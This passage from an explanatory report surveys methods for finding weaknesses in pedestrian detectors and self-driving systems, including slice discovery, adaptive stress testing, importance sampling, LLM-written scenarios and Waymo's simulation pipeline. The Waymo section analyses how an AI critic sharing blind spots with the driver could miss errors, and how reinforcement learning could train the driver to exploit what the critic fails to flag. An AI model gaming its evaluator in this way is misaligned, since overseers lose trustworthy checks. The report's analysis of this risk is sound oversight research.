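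Testing a slice on images that played no part in the search gives further protection. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how much this helps in *Measurement Under Selection*, using a language model's answers to questions about documents and other texts. In one audit, the strongest pattern found in half of the data was an error rate 67 percentage points higher for questions that needed a long chain of lookups. In the other half, the difference was 48 points. They also shuffled the errors so that any pattern was due to chance. With a 10% limit, Benjamini–Hochberg reported at least one pattern in 5% to 7% of the shuffled audits, but only about 1.5% of the shuffled audits had a pattern that reappeared in the second half. Their own method, JANUS, gave more false reports than Benjamini–Hochberg.

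On small test sets, by contrast, JANUS can miss large differences. In simulations with 75 to 80 examples in each half, it confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of simulations. If JANUS finds no weak slices in a test set of that size, this is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

### Clustering similar images

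Domino, the method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, is now mainly a baseline for newer ones. It computes an embedding of each image with CLIP, then fits a statistical model that groups images with similar embeddings, true labels and predictions. A setting controls how much weight the labels and predictions get. If the weight is too low, a group might contain all night scenes, whether or not the tested model got them right, and if it is too high, a group might contain every error, with no common theme.

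To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, so that the description doesn't merely name the class. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, Domino's first phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of slice. When the weakness came from a correlated feature, like the chest drains, Domino's clustering did worse than a crude baseline that sorts images by true label and prediction. This is a serious gap for auditors, because attribute reliance produces such slices.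 The researchers warn that such tools could give their users a false sense of security.

A description can also be wrong about why the model fails. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that the descriptions usually come from a separate language model with no connection to how the tested model reached its answers. They group errors by the tested model's own intermediate concepts, but this requires a network built to predict human-readable concepts and derive its answer from them. Ordinary pedestrian detectors don't work that way, so an auditor using this method would have to test a different model from the one in the car.

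An object detector can miss one of ten pedestrians in a street picture, so *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters individual errors rather than whole images. For each false alarm or miss, the system crops the box and a region twice its size, then joins the embeddings of the two crops so that the clustering also takes the surroundings into account. A clustering program looks for dense groups of errors and leaves out isolated ones. The system then adds nearby correct detections to compute each group's precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds).

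VISLIX uses two models to explain a slice. LLaVA, which can process images, answers preset questions about each error, such as what the weather is or what blocks the view. GPT-3.5 generates up to ten follow-up questions, writes an explanation for each error and then summarises the explanations for the whole slice.

Yan and colleagues ran the system on four detectors they had trained on everyday photographs. It found 7 slices for dogs, 13 for cars, 15 for chairs and 24 for people. In one slice of the car detector, precision was only 0.12, largely because the detector mistook motorcycles for cars. Some slices also contained labelling mistakes, such as a car the detector found but the human labeller had not marked. A high error rate may therefore mean the labels need fixing.

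Users can also type in a hypothesis. An engineer who searched for cars in snow got a slice with 5 false alarms and 8 misses, a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only 3 correct detections. But the search covers explanations of errors, and the system adds correct detections only if they resemble those errors, so these figures are not the detector's error rates in snow. To measure those, the engineer would need all the snowy pictures, including the ones the detector handled well.

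Six practitioners in driver assistance and automated driving rated the explanations. They agreed with 65%, were neutral about 21% and disagreed with 14%. According to one explanation, the dog detector failed because it mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but the more likely cause was that they covered part of the dog. LLaVA and GPT-3.5 are old models, so newer ones might make fewer of these mistakes.

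Yan and colleagues improved the person detector by training it for one more round on pictures resembling eight of its weak slices. Its average precision rose from 75.4 to 78.8, whereas an extra round on the original training set lowered it to 72.7. They measured precision on the same images in which they had found the slices, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

### Starting from conditions that people set

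An engineer can do little with a cluster of images that nobody can describe. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start from attributes that people choose beforehand. They take these from the operational design domain, which sets out the conditions a system is meant to handle, such as the situations in which a car may drive itself. When a model does poorly on a group of images defined by these attributes, called a weak slice, the team knows which pictures to collect, and safety engineers can use the result directly in their arguments about the car's safety.

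Few test sets have such labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues crop each pedestrian from the picture and let CLIP label sex, age, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. A program called SliceLine then goes through all slices defined by one or two attributes and ranks them by

score = 0.95 × (slice error − overall error) / overall error − 0.05 × (images outside the slice / images inside it).

The second term penalises small slices heavily. If the 200 pedestrians with a 15% miss rate come from a test set of 10,000, their slice scores −0.55. A slice of 2,000 with a miss rate of 8% scores 0.37 and ranks above it, although each person in it is in less danger. An auditor who cares about small groups would have to change the weights. SliceLine's ranking also doesn't test for statistical significance. Repantis and colleagues found that SliceLine returned high-error groups on two public benchmarks where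 no pattern passed their checks.

CLIP's labels are often wrong, so people checked 60 images for each attribute. In BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes, 69% of the pedestrians that CLIP had labelled "young" really were young. In Cityscapes, another street collection, the share was 56%, and in RailSem19, which shows railway scenes, it was 42%. Wrong labels make weak slices look better than they are. If many of the supposed children are adults, whom the detector finds more easily, the miss rate for "children" comes out too low. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with

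corrected miss rate = (a × q − b × (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1),

where

- a is the miss rate among pedestrians labelled as children, and b the miss rate among those labelled as adults;
- p is the share of "child" labels that are right, and q the share of "adult" labels that are right.

Suppose the detector misses 30% of children and 10% of adults, p = 0.60, and q = 0.95. The miss rate is then 0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 10% = 22% for the group labelled "child" and 11% for the group labelled "adult". The formula gives (0.22 × 0.95 − 0.11 × 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.30, the true rate for children. If p + q is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information, and the method discards the slice.

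Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on celebrity portraits with human labels. A general image classifier failed to recognise a person in 5.6% of them, often because it took a hat for the main object. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. On average over the seven slices that the method ranked worst, the uncorrected rates were 16 percentage points too low and the corrected rates were off by 10 points. The corrected rates were too high in six of the seven slices, which the researchers consider the safer mistake.

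The formula assumes that the tested model fails equally often on correctly and incorrectly labelled people. This is doubtful for pedestrians, since someone in shadow and half behind a van is hard for CLIP to label and for the detector to find. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption doesn't always hold. They derived extra terms for such cases but left them out of the search, because estimating them would take too much human labelling.

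Label errors weaken the driving results. On BDD100k, the worst slice was partly hidden pedestrians in sharp pictures, with a corrected miss rate of 22% against about 6% overall. BDD100k's human-made labels record who is partly hidden, so that half of the description is reliable. But all five of the worst slices include "not blurry", and only 48% of those labels were right. This makes the denominator in the correction formula 0.48 + 0.71 − 1, or 0.19, and dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by about five.

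On Cityscapes, the miss rate was highest for adults with dark skin, at 10.5% compared with 1.5% overall, but only 55% of the "dark skin" labels were right. Earlier studies found that pedestrian detectors miss people at almost the same rate across skin tones, so this result needs to be checked with human labels. In the railway scenes, the published miss rate for young people with dark skin is 100%. However, the published gap between this group and the average implies that the formula for the miss rate actually gave about 110%, which is impossible.

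Gannamaneni and colleagues also excluded pedestrians who take up few pixels, because neither CLIP nor people could label them reliably. They argue that these pedestrians are usually far away and less urgent. But children also take up few pixels, so the search leaves out some of the people most at risk.

In the portrait test, the method gave clearer descriptions than clustering. Domino's top slice contained 64% of the classifier's errors, with descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". The comparison favours predefined attributes, because each method's score depended partly on its overlap with weak slices defined by those same attributes. Clustering can in principle find weaknesses that nobody listed in advance.

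### Failure hypotheses from a language model

A list of attributes also captures relations between objects poorly. The tags "bicycle", "partly hidden" and "person" fit an image whether the person is in front of the bicycle or behind it. In December 2025, a team at Apple proposed a method that starts from whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) gives a language model a short description of the task and asks it for conditions likely to cause errors. It also has the model derive hypotheses from captions of sample images, to catch peculiarities of the test set.

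For each detection or error, a second model that can process images then outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the hypothesis applies to that part of the picture. The probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no" is the matching score, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. Zhang and colleagues keep only cases with scores above 0.5, sort them by score and fit a line to the errors in each successive stretch of the list. They accept the hypothesis if the slope of the steepest line exceeds a set threshold.

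The hypotheses about dumpsters that look like trucks and suitcases that will not close passed this test. The hypothesis about very distant cars failed because errors did not rise steadily with the score. There were too few cars hidden behind trees to decide whether the hypothesis about them held.

Taking the steepest of many lines again risks chance findings, especially because a stretch may contain as few as five cases. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which performed about as well and remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. An auditor who has to defend the findings should prefer that version.

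One benchmark for comparing methods contains more than 12,000 images of everyday objects, traffic and faces. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, and defined 42 weak slices, or groups of images on which a model fails. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. For the detectors, a method's score was the share of its ten highest-ranked images for a slice that belonged to that slice. GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2, the best method based on attribute tags, scored 0.63. When HiBug2 used the same language model as GH-ESD, the two were almost level over the top five images, with GH-ESD at 0.78 and HiBug2 at 0.77.

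GH-ESD also gave people far less to read, producing 102 slices compared with HiBug2's 3,666. Of GH-ESD's slices, 74% related to a slice the experts had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. GH-ESD covered 90% of the experts' slices, and HiBug2 covered 71%. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged which slices were related. The benchmark is also cleaner than real data, because Zhang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside the 42 slices with correct answers.

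Another experiment used the bicycle slice to improve a detector. Additional training on all pictures with bicycles raised average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. When the training gave more weight to bicycles partly hidden by people, average precision reached 33.6.

### Groups missing from the data

None of these methods can find a failure on something the test set doesn't contain. If the set has no images of wheelchair users, a clustering program has no such images to group, and a language model can propose "person in a wheelchair" but no images will match. Zhang and colleagues call this a basic limit of slice discovery, and Gannamaneni and colleagues note that a test set may cover too little of the domain where the system will operate.

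A test set can also contain too few examples of a condition to reveal a failure. If a detector misses 15% of wheelchair users and the test set has ten of them, there is a one in five chance that it misses none. An auditor should therefore report how many examples each required condition had, including conditions where the search found no failures. Generating new images can supply the missing wheelchair users. Searching labelled data gives error rates on real photographs, but only for the people who appear in them.

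## Searching simulated traffic for failures

An object detector tested on still pictures only outputs boxes and scores, but a moving car acts on those outputs, and its actions change the next picture. If it brakes late for a pedestrian, she is closer in the next frame, and if it steers around a parked van, somebody behind the van may come into view. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that a driving system often runs its components hundreds or thousands of times in one test scenario, and that their outputs continually affect later sensor data. This feedback makes failures hard to trace, because a crash in the eighth second may result from a wrong position estimate in the third.

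The simplest way to test a sequence is to replay a recording. Engineers feed the sensor data from a real drive into new software and check what it would do. This works as long as the software does what the recorded car did. If the software brakes two seconds earlier, the recorded images still show the view from the old position, and the recorded car behind doesn't react.

In closed-loop simulation, the simulator updates everything's position after each action by the tested car and lets the other road users react. This requires a model of how people and vehicles behave and, if the test includes perception, a model of what the scene looks like to the car's sensors. Many simulations leave out the sensor model and give the planning software exact positions, so they can't reveal when the detector would miss a pedestrian.

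### Stating the search as a mathematical problem

Let sₜ be the state of the simulated world at step t, including every position and speed. Let xₜ be the disturbance, which covers everything the tester can vary at that step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in the car's estimate of her position. The tested software receives its observations and acts, and the simulator computes the next state. A failure is any state in a set E, such as the set of all states in which the car touches a pedestrian. The tester needs a disturbance model, p(xₜ | sₜ), which gives the probability of each disturbance in real traffic.

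*Black box safety validation*, an overview from the Stanford AI Lab, distinguishes three tasks: finding any sequence of disturbances that ends in E, finding the most likely such sequence, and estimating the probability that a drive ends in E. Even the first can be hard, because with only five possible disturbances at each of 100 steps there are about 10⁷⁰ sequences, and in a well-built system very few of them end in a crash.

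An engineer may learn little from a crash alone. An oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, causing a collision that no software could prevent. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely failure.

### Adaptive stress testing

For a drive of n steps, the objective is to

maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), on condition that the final state is in E.

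Lee and colleagues give this job to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent controls the environment, and the tested software drives as usual. The agent receives

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step;
- a bonus R at the end, if the drive ended in a failure;
- −d at the end, if it did not, where d is the miss distance, such as how close the car came to the pedestrian.

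Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among sequences that end in a crash, the most likely one scores highest. The miss distance helps before the agent has caused its first crash, because missing by one metre scores better than missing by ten.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a test at a crosswalk. The car starts 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second, so without braking it would arrive in about three seconds. A pedestrian walks towards its path at one metre per second. The agent controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors.

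Suppose, with invented numbers, that this drive has three steps. At each step nothing unusual happens with probability 0.90, the sensors misplace the pedestrian with probability 0.08, or she suddenly stops or runs with probability 0.02. Three of the 27 possible sequences might turn out like this, with R set to 100:

| Sequence | Outcome | Probability | Sum of logs | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
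| sensor error, sensor error, nothing | collision | 0.00576 | −5.16 | 94.84 |
| nothing, sudden move, sensor error | collision | 0.00144 | −6.54 | 93.46 |
| nothing, nothing, nothing | misses by 3 m | 0.729 | −0.32 | −3.32 |

The agent should settle on the first sequence. An engineer would learn from it that two position errors in a row are enough to cause a crash, even if the pedestrian does nothing unexpected. The bonus R has to be large because with R = 0, the uneventful crossing would score −3.32, higher than either collision, and the agent would learn not to disturb the car.

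The method needs little access to the system under test. The simulator only has to report the probability of each step, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. They received the prototypes as compiled software with a hidden internal state. Their agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, and it could return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds. They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one of them. A carmaker could use this version to check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

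*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In that paper, an agent that used deep neural networks found failures more efficiently than the tree search from the aircraft work, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided and to rediscover the same few kinds. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a wider range of failures. The result also depends on the disturbance model. If the model makes running pedestrians rarer than they really are, the search will favor other crashes and may never find the ones involving running pedestrians. The system may still have failures even when the search finds none.

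### From a found failure to a failure rate

The agent steers towards crashes, so the share of its simulations that end in a crash reflects how good it is at causing them. The probability of the most likely failure doesn't give a failure rate either. As Koren and colleagues point out, no other single failure can be more likely, but many less likely ones can add up. In the example, the two collisions together have a probability of 0.0072, a quarter more than the first alone. A realistic simulator allows very many slightly different sequences that end the same way.

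The direct way to estimate the total is to draw disturbances from the model p, run many simulations and count the failures. This takes too long for rare failures. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), reliably estimating a one-in-a-billion probability of a near collision requires billions of simulated encounters.

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws disturbances from a different distribution, q, that favours dangerous ones. With N simulations,

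estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ fᵢ,

where

- fᵢ is 1 if simulation i ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't;
- wᵢ is the product, over all steps of simulation i, of p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ).

Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road in one of every 1,000 real crossings, and the tester makes her run in half of the simulated ones. Each simulation in which she runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 100 of 1,000 simulations end in a collision, all of them with a running pedestrian, the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or two collisions in 10,000 crossings. The unweighted collision rate of 10% would be 500 times too high. Without importance sampling, 1,000 simulations would probably have produced no collisions.

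The estimated collision rate is only as accurate as the figure of one in 1,000. If pedestrians run in one of 200 crossings, the true rate is five times the estimate, and more simulations won't reveal the mistake.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested different choices of q in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. One of their cases was a crosswalk with 100 steps and five disturbed quantities per step. From ten million ordinary simulations, they estimated the true collision probability at 5.9 in 100,000. They then ran each method ten times, with 50,000 simulations per run. Ordinary sampling, which should produce only about three collisions in 50,000 simulations, was off by 28% on average. Their own method, in which q depends on the current state, was off by 9%. Two older importance sampling methods were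 off by 22% and 41%, so importance sampling does not always beat ordinary sampling.

Another of their cases shows how importance sampling can go wrong without any visible sign. A controller had to keep upright a pendulum that could fall to the left or right. One of the older methods learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average but varied little from run to run, so a tester who took this consistency for accuracy would have reported about half the true risk. The formula is guaranteed to give the right answer on average only if q gives some probability to every failure that can occur under p.

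*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a whole driving system, including its perception. On a simulated highway, importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary sampling.

### Scenarios written by language models

These algorithms adjust the numbers in a scenario, but somebody first has to decide what the scenario contains, such as a crosswalk, a pedestrian and a parked van. Engineers have usually written a program specifying these contents for each kind of test. Language models can now write the program from a description, a traffic law or a crash report.

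The model may invent things, so *PlannerForge* (2026) limits it to turning a request into a few fixed fields, such as the city, the traffic density and the mix of vehicles. Conventional tools then supply the map and the movements. *PlannerForge* relies on a format check to catch the remaining errors, but this check can't detect a valid value that doesn't match the request, such as medium traffic when the user asked for heavy.

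*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write more but checks its output more strictly. A user describes a situation, such as a car cutting in closely ahead. The model translates it into signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time, for example that a gap falls below a set distance within three seconds. Each condition names the road user that may be moved to meet it. A program checks the draft and returns any errors to the model for repair. A solver then changes an existing traffic scene as little as it can to meet the conditions.

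The solver first moves the attacking car against a tested car that doesn't react, then computes the tested car's response from the moment the attack becomes visible. A scenario counts as valid only if the tested car can avoid the crash, which rules out the unavoidable crashes that Corso and colleagues complained of. Naming the road user that each condition can move turned out to be essential. When Zeng and colleagues let each condition move both cars, the share of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1%, because the solver kept the tested car safe by moving the attacker back.

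Those percentages come from specifications that did not need a language model to draft them. When six language models drafted the specifications, 152 of 698 attempts gave a valid scenario, compared with 100 of 698 when the models wrote program code for the solver to optimise. The comparison that the group had fixed beforehand showed a difference of only 4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −8 to +14, so it is unclear whether drafting specifications works better. Most attempts fail with either approach, but the method is useful because a program can filter out the failures. The valid scenarios covered 11 of the 16 crash types that the public traffic data could express, and these 11 types make up 46.9% of all crashes in the US statistics that the group used.

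Two planners based on neural networks failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the new scenarios than on the unedited scenes. The group could also make the scenarios harder by changing one constant, which sets how strongly the tested car must brake. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each planner failed, on two collections of traffic scenes called nuScenes and CommonRoad:

| Scenario | Flow Planner, default / harder | Diffusion Planner, default / harder |
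|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes, nuScenes | 13% / 42% | 8% / 11% |
| Car ahead brakes, CommonRoad | 14% / 57% | 9% / 28% |
| Car cuts in, nuScenes | 9% / 58% | 2% / 15% |

Changing one setting raises the failure rate from 9% to 58%, so the rate can't be used as a measure of risk on a road. The comparison between the planners is more informative, since Diffusion Planner failed less often in every row. Both planners receive the positions of other vehicles directly, so the results do not cover perception.

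Other groups start from written rules. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, present SLaFE, in which GPT-4o-mini turns a traffic law into a list of conditions for breaking it. A search program then mutates scenarios and keeps those with a high value of

critical score = area where driving would break the law and the car can go / whole area where the car can go.

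SLaFE searches for simulated traffic that makes a self-driving car break traffic laws. It might, for instance, place other vehicles where the car could otherwise have gone legally. In tests on Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system, SLaFE got the car to break all ten selected laws, while VioHawk, the best earlier program, got it to break nine. Four of the ten laws concern parking, so a violation is not necessarily dangerous.

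SLaFE needed 5.1 minutes per law on average and VioHawk 9.0, but Liu and colleagues time each law from when SLaFE breaks the previous one. Work on earlier laws can therefore shorten the time for later ones. When they stopped SLaFE from sharing scenarios between laws, it broke nine laws at 8.6 minutes each, about the same as VioHawk, so its speed comes mainly from the sharing. The language model helps by saving labour, because VioHawk needs people to design its starting scenes by hand.

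Crash reports are another source of scenarios. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) turns them into simulations for Autoware, another open-source driving system. In most cases, automatic checks counted as many rule violations as human assessors did. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) uses language models to write variations on a failure that a search has already found. Its evaluation separates variants that fail for the original reason from those that fail for a different one. An audit needs the same distinction, because 50 reported collisions could all come from one fault, and an apparent repeat of a known fault could be a new one.

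### Faults in cameras and computers

A test can also keep the traffic the same and introduce faults into what the car perceives or computes. *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, from April 2026, does this for a small robot on a track. The researchers used about 10,000 fault descriptions from a language model, such as fog, glare or a blurred lens, to turn 796 real pictures into more than 350,000.

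The researchers evaluated 460 fault scenarios. In the worst, the typical error in locating the centre of the lane was 0.209 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.105 on clean pictures. The language model had labelled that scenario "slight" fog, so its labels are a poor guide to severity. The published figures are also inconsistent. A second measure, R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, fell only from 0.85 to 0.755. If the error had doubled on comparable pictures, R² should have fallen to about 0.41, so they probably did not measure clean and faulty pictures in the same way.

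The study also has no comparison with randomly chosen faults, so it doesn't show whether the language model helped. The researchers leave that comparison to future work, but they cite one for LOFT, a 2025 system in which GPT-4o helped choose among 17 types of fault in a simulated car's software. LOFT found over 90% more critical faults than random choice did. The lane-following test scored single pictures, and errors never affected the robot's movement, so it doesn't show whether the robot would have left its lane.

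*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, October 2026) runs driving software on the kind of small computer a vehicle would carry and connects it to a simulator. This setup, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, exposes delays and computing errors that a pure simulation would miss. A language model receives an ordinary driving scenario and the type, timing and severity of a fault, such as dropped camera frames. It then writes a program for a scenario that includes the fault's effects.

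The researchers trained the model on 600 combinations of scenario and fault and tested it on 200 others. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control, 96% of the model's programs compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, so about 89% were usable. When an untrained model wrote each program in one attempt, 68% compiled and 81% of those ran to the end, so about 55% were usable. A score for how well the scenarios kept their intended content rose from 0.45 to 0.89. This gain is less certain because the AI model that assigned the score had also guided the corrections in the training data.

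FaultGene's tests mostly led to the same conclusions as tests engineers prepared by hand. Dropped frames impaired overtaking most and following another car least. But FaultGene's overtaking tests were too easy. With 10% of frames missing, the car completed 62% of overtaking runs in FaultGene's tests, compared with 55% in the hand-made ones.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that FaultGene cuts the preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes, which is 72 times faster. For a whole test campaign with 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, the total time falls by just over half, from 440 hours to 203, because the runs take 200 hours either way. These figures exclude the work of building the training set, which required hand-made tests for comparison.

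### World models that generate sensor data

To test perception and planning together, a simulator has to produce what the sensors would record. Older simulators draw the scene with computer graphics, as video games do, or reconstruct it from a recorded drive. A world model is a generative AI model that produces the sensor data or traffic and continues it in response to the car's actions.

In February 2026, the robotaxi operator Waymo announced the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos and generates scenes a user can move through. Waymo trained it further to produce the output of its cars' sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and records a scene as a cloud of points.

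Engineers can control a simulation by specifying the car's driving actions, arranging the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or describing the weather and time of day in words. They can also supply an ordinary dashcam video. The model generates matching camera images and lidar points. In one published example, the simulation follows a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then switches to generated images as Waymo's software takes evasive action.

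The main advantage of the world model over reconstruction is that the simulated car can leave the recorded path. If the car takes a different route, a reconstructed scene has gaps wherever the original cameras did not record, while the world model fills them in using patterns learned in training. Testers can then ask whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. But the filled-in part is a guess. If the new route leads past a van, the model generates whatever is behind it, which may or may not include a child.

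Waymo's other examples include a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant on the road and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. The company acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, and it has built a more efficient version for long scenes. Waymo says it has driven billions of miles in simulation and nearly 200 million miles without a driver on real roads. Readers cannot work out a failure rate from the simulated total without also knowing how the company chose the scenes and how often each occurs in real traffic.

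Waymo describes the results as highly realistic, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained neither benchmark results nor independent evaluations. For rare events, there may be few real recordings to compare with the simulation. Genie 3 could learn from videos what an elephant looks like, but checking the laser points on a simulated elephant requires a real lidar recording of one.

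### The gap between simulation and the road

Simulated sensor data can look realistic to a person but affect a detector differently from real data. For example, a simulator that drew the reflective strips from the IIHS tests as bright patches on a jacket might not reproduce the trouble that some real cars had with them.

The MIT group's crosswalk experiment with SAIA suggests a gap between results on generated and real pictures. The detector scored both kinds about equally when the pedestrians were on a crosswalk, but it scored the real pictures far lower when the pedestrians were not on one. The two sets of pictures also differed in other ways, and the image generator was not built for driving tests. Still, an auditor who had used only the generated pictures would have badly underestimated the detector's problem with pedestrians who were not on a crosswalk.

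Simulated behaviour also differs from real behaviour. Zeng and colleagues compared the accelerations of simulated and recorded cars by measuring how far one set of values would have to shift, on average, to match the other. Two random halves of the nuScenes recordings differed by 0.15 metres per second squared. Cars from an AI traffic model differed from the recordings by 0.47 before any editing, and the attacking cars in the finished scenarios differed by 0.89. The 0.47 difference matters more because that traffic was meant to be ordinary, whereas attackers are supposed to drive unusually.

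Developers have several replies. Waymo describes its conversion of dashcam videos as the most realistic option because the scenes come from real footage. This helps with the camera images, but a dashcam has no lidar, so the model still has to generate the laser points. Yuan and Kurdahi make a different part of the test more realistic by running the software on real hardware, though with simulated sensor data. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that testing on public roads is worse because it endangers people and would take billions of miles to support a claim about rare accidents.

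The gap between simulation and reality does less harm when a simulation finds a failure, because engineers can restage the situation on a test track and see whether the real car fails too. When the simulation finds no failures, they have nothing to restage. To judge how far to trust that result, they could recreate scenes from recorded drives in the simulator and count how many pedestrians the car's perception system misses in each version.

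## Judging what counts as bad driving, and what still reached the road

Every search for failures in simulated traffic needs a definition of failure. The simplest is a collision, but that is too crude because it includes crashes that the tested car could not have avoided and misses some dangerous driving. A car that drives past a school bus with its stop arm out, for example, usually hits nobody because no child is crossing. Collisions also vary widely in severity. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo has reported to the US government, the impact changed each vehicle's velocity by less than 1 mph.

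Written rules, such as the traffic laws that SLaFE uses, catch dangerous driving that happens to end well. But rules have exceptions and can conflict, as when a police officer waves cars through a red light. A program can apply a rule only to what it has recognised, so "Do not enter a closed lane" has no effect if the software doesn't register a row of cones as a closure.

A critic is an AI model that flags or grades bad behaviour in real or simulated driving. It can account for context and grade things that no law covers, such as jerky braking. However, its standard comes from its training, so people can't inspect it as they could a written rule, and it can be wrong.

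After a crash, a tester may also want to know whether a competent human driver would have avoided it. The tester can estimate this by running a model of a human driver through the same situation in simulation. Waymo uses all of these methods.

### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from December 2025, describes one large AI model that the company uses to make a driver, a simulator and a critic. One part of this foundation model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another part, trained with Google's Gemini, reasons more slowly about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane is clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.

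Waymo adapts the foundation model into a large "teacher" for each of the three jobs. The teachers are too big to run in a car or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles, so the company trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. The student critics search driving logs for problematic scenes and grade the driving.

Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a cyclist when it could have slowed down earlier. The event would go through Waymo's cycle like this:

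1. The critic flags the braking in the log.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives, such as slowing down two seconds sooner, and adds them to the driver's training data.
3. The retrained driver faces test scenes in the simulator, and the critic checks that the fix works.
4. The company applies its safety framework, which requires the "absence of unreasonable risk", and then releases the new version to the fleet.

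The critic also helps to train the driver by reinforcement learning, in a faster loop that never leaves the simulator.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, reports that the critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation. It checks safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness in turns and comfort in braking, so engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases. Feedback from riders and communities, including complaints, can also start the cycle. People take part in the decision to release.

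In the same post, Waymo writes that without a good critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". A separately trained critic reduces this risk. It also has an advantage over the driver because it has the log, which includes what happened next. But the critic and the driver come from the same foundation model. If that model is poor at recognising some kind of lane closure, the driver may enter the closed lane and the critic may not flag the mistake.

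The cycle would not correct such a blind spot by itself. The critic would not flag the behaviour, so Waymo would generate no better alternatives, and a later version that did the same thing would pass in simulation. Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse, since it trains the driver to do whatever the critic grades well, including bad driving that the critic misses. Neither post gives the critic's miss rate. Waymo could measure it by having people review a random sample of drives that the critic had passed.

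A separate AI-based layer inside the car also compares every path the driver proposes with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent, but according to the December post, the foundation model's list of objects and road features makes this validation possible, and the model's decoder also produces signals for it. The layer can therefore catch a bad plan when the model has perceived the road correctly, but it is less likely to catch a plan that seems sensible only because the model has perceived the road incorrectly.

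### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo introduced the Reference Driver (ReD), a model of a human driver. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, estimated when an attentive person would react to a threat. ReD also simulates what the person would do, such as braking, swerving or both. According to Waymo, ReD runs without human annotation, so it could cover test sets with thousands of scenarios.

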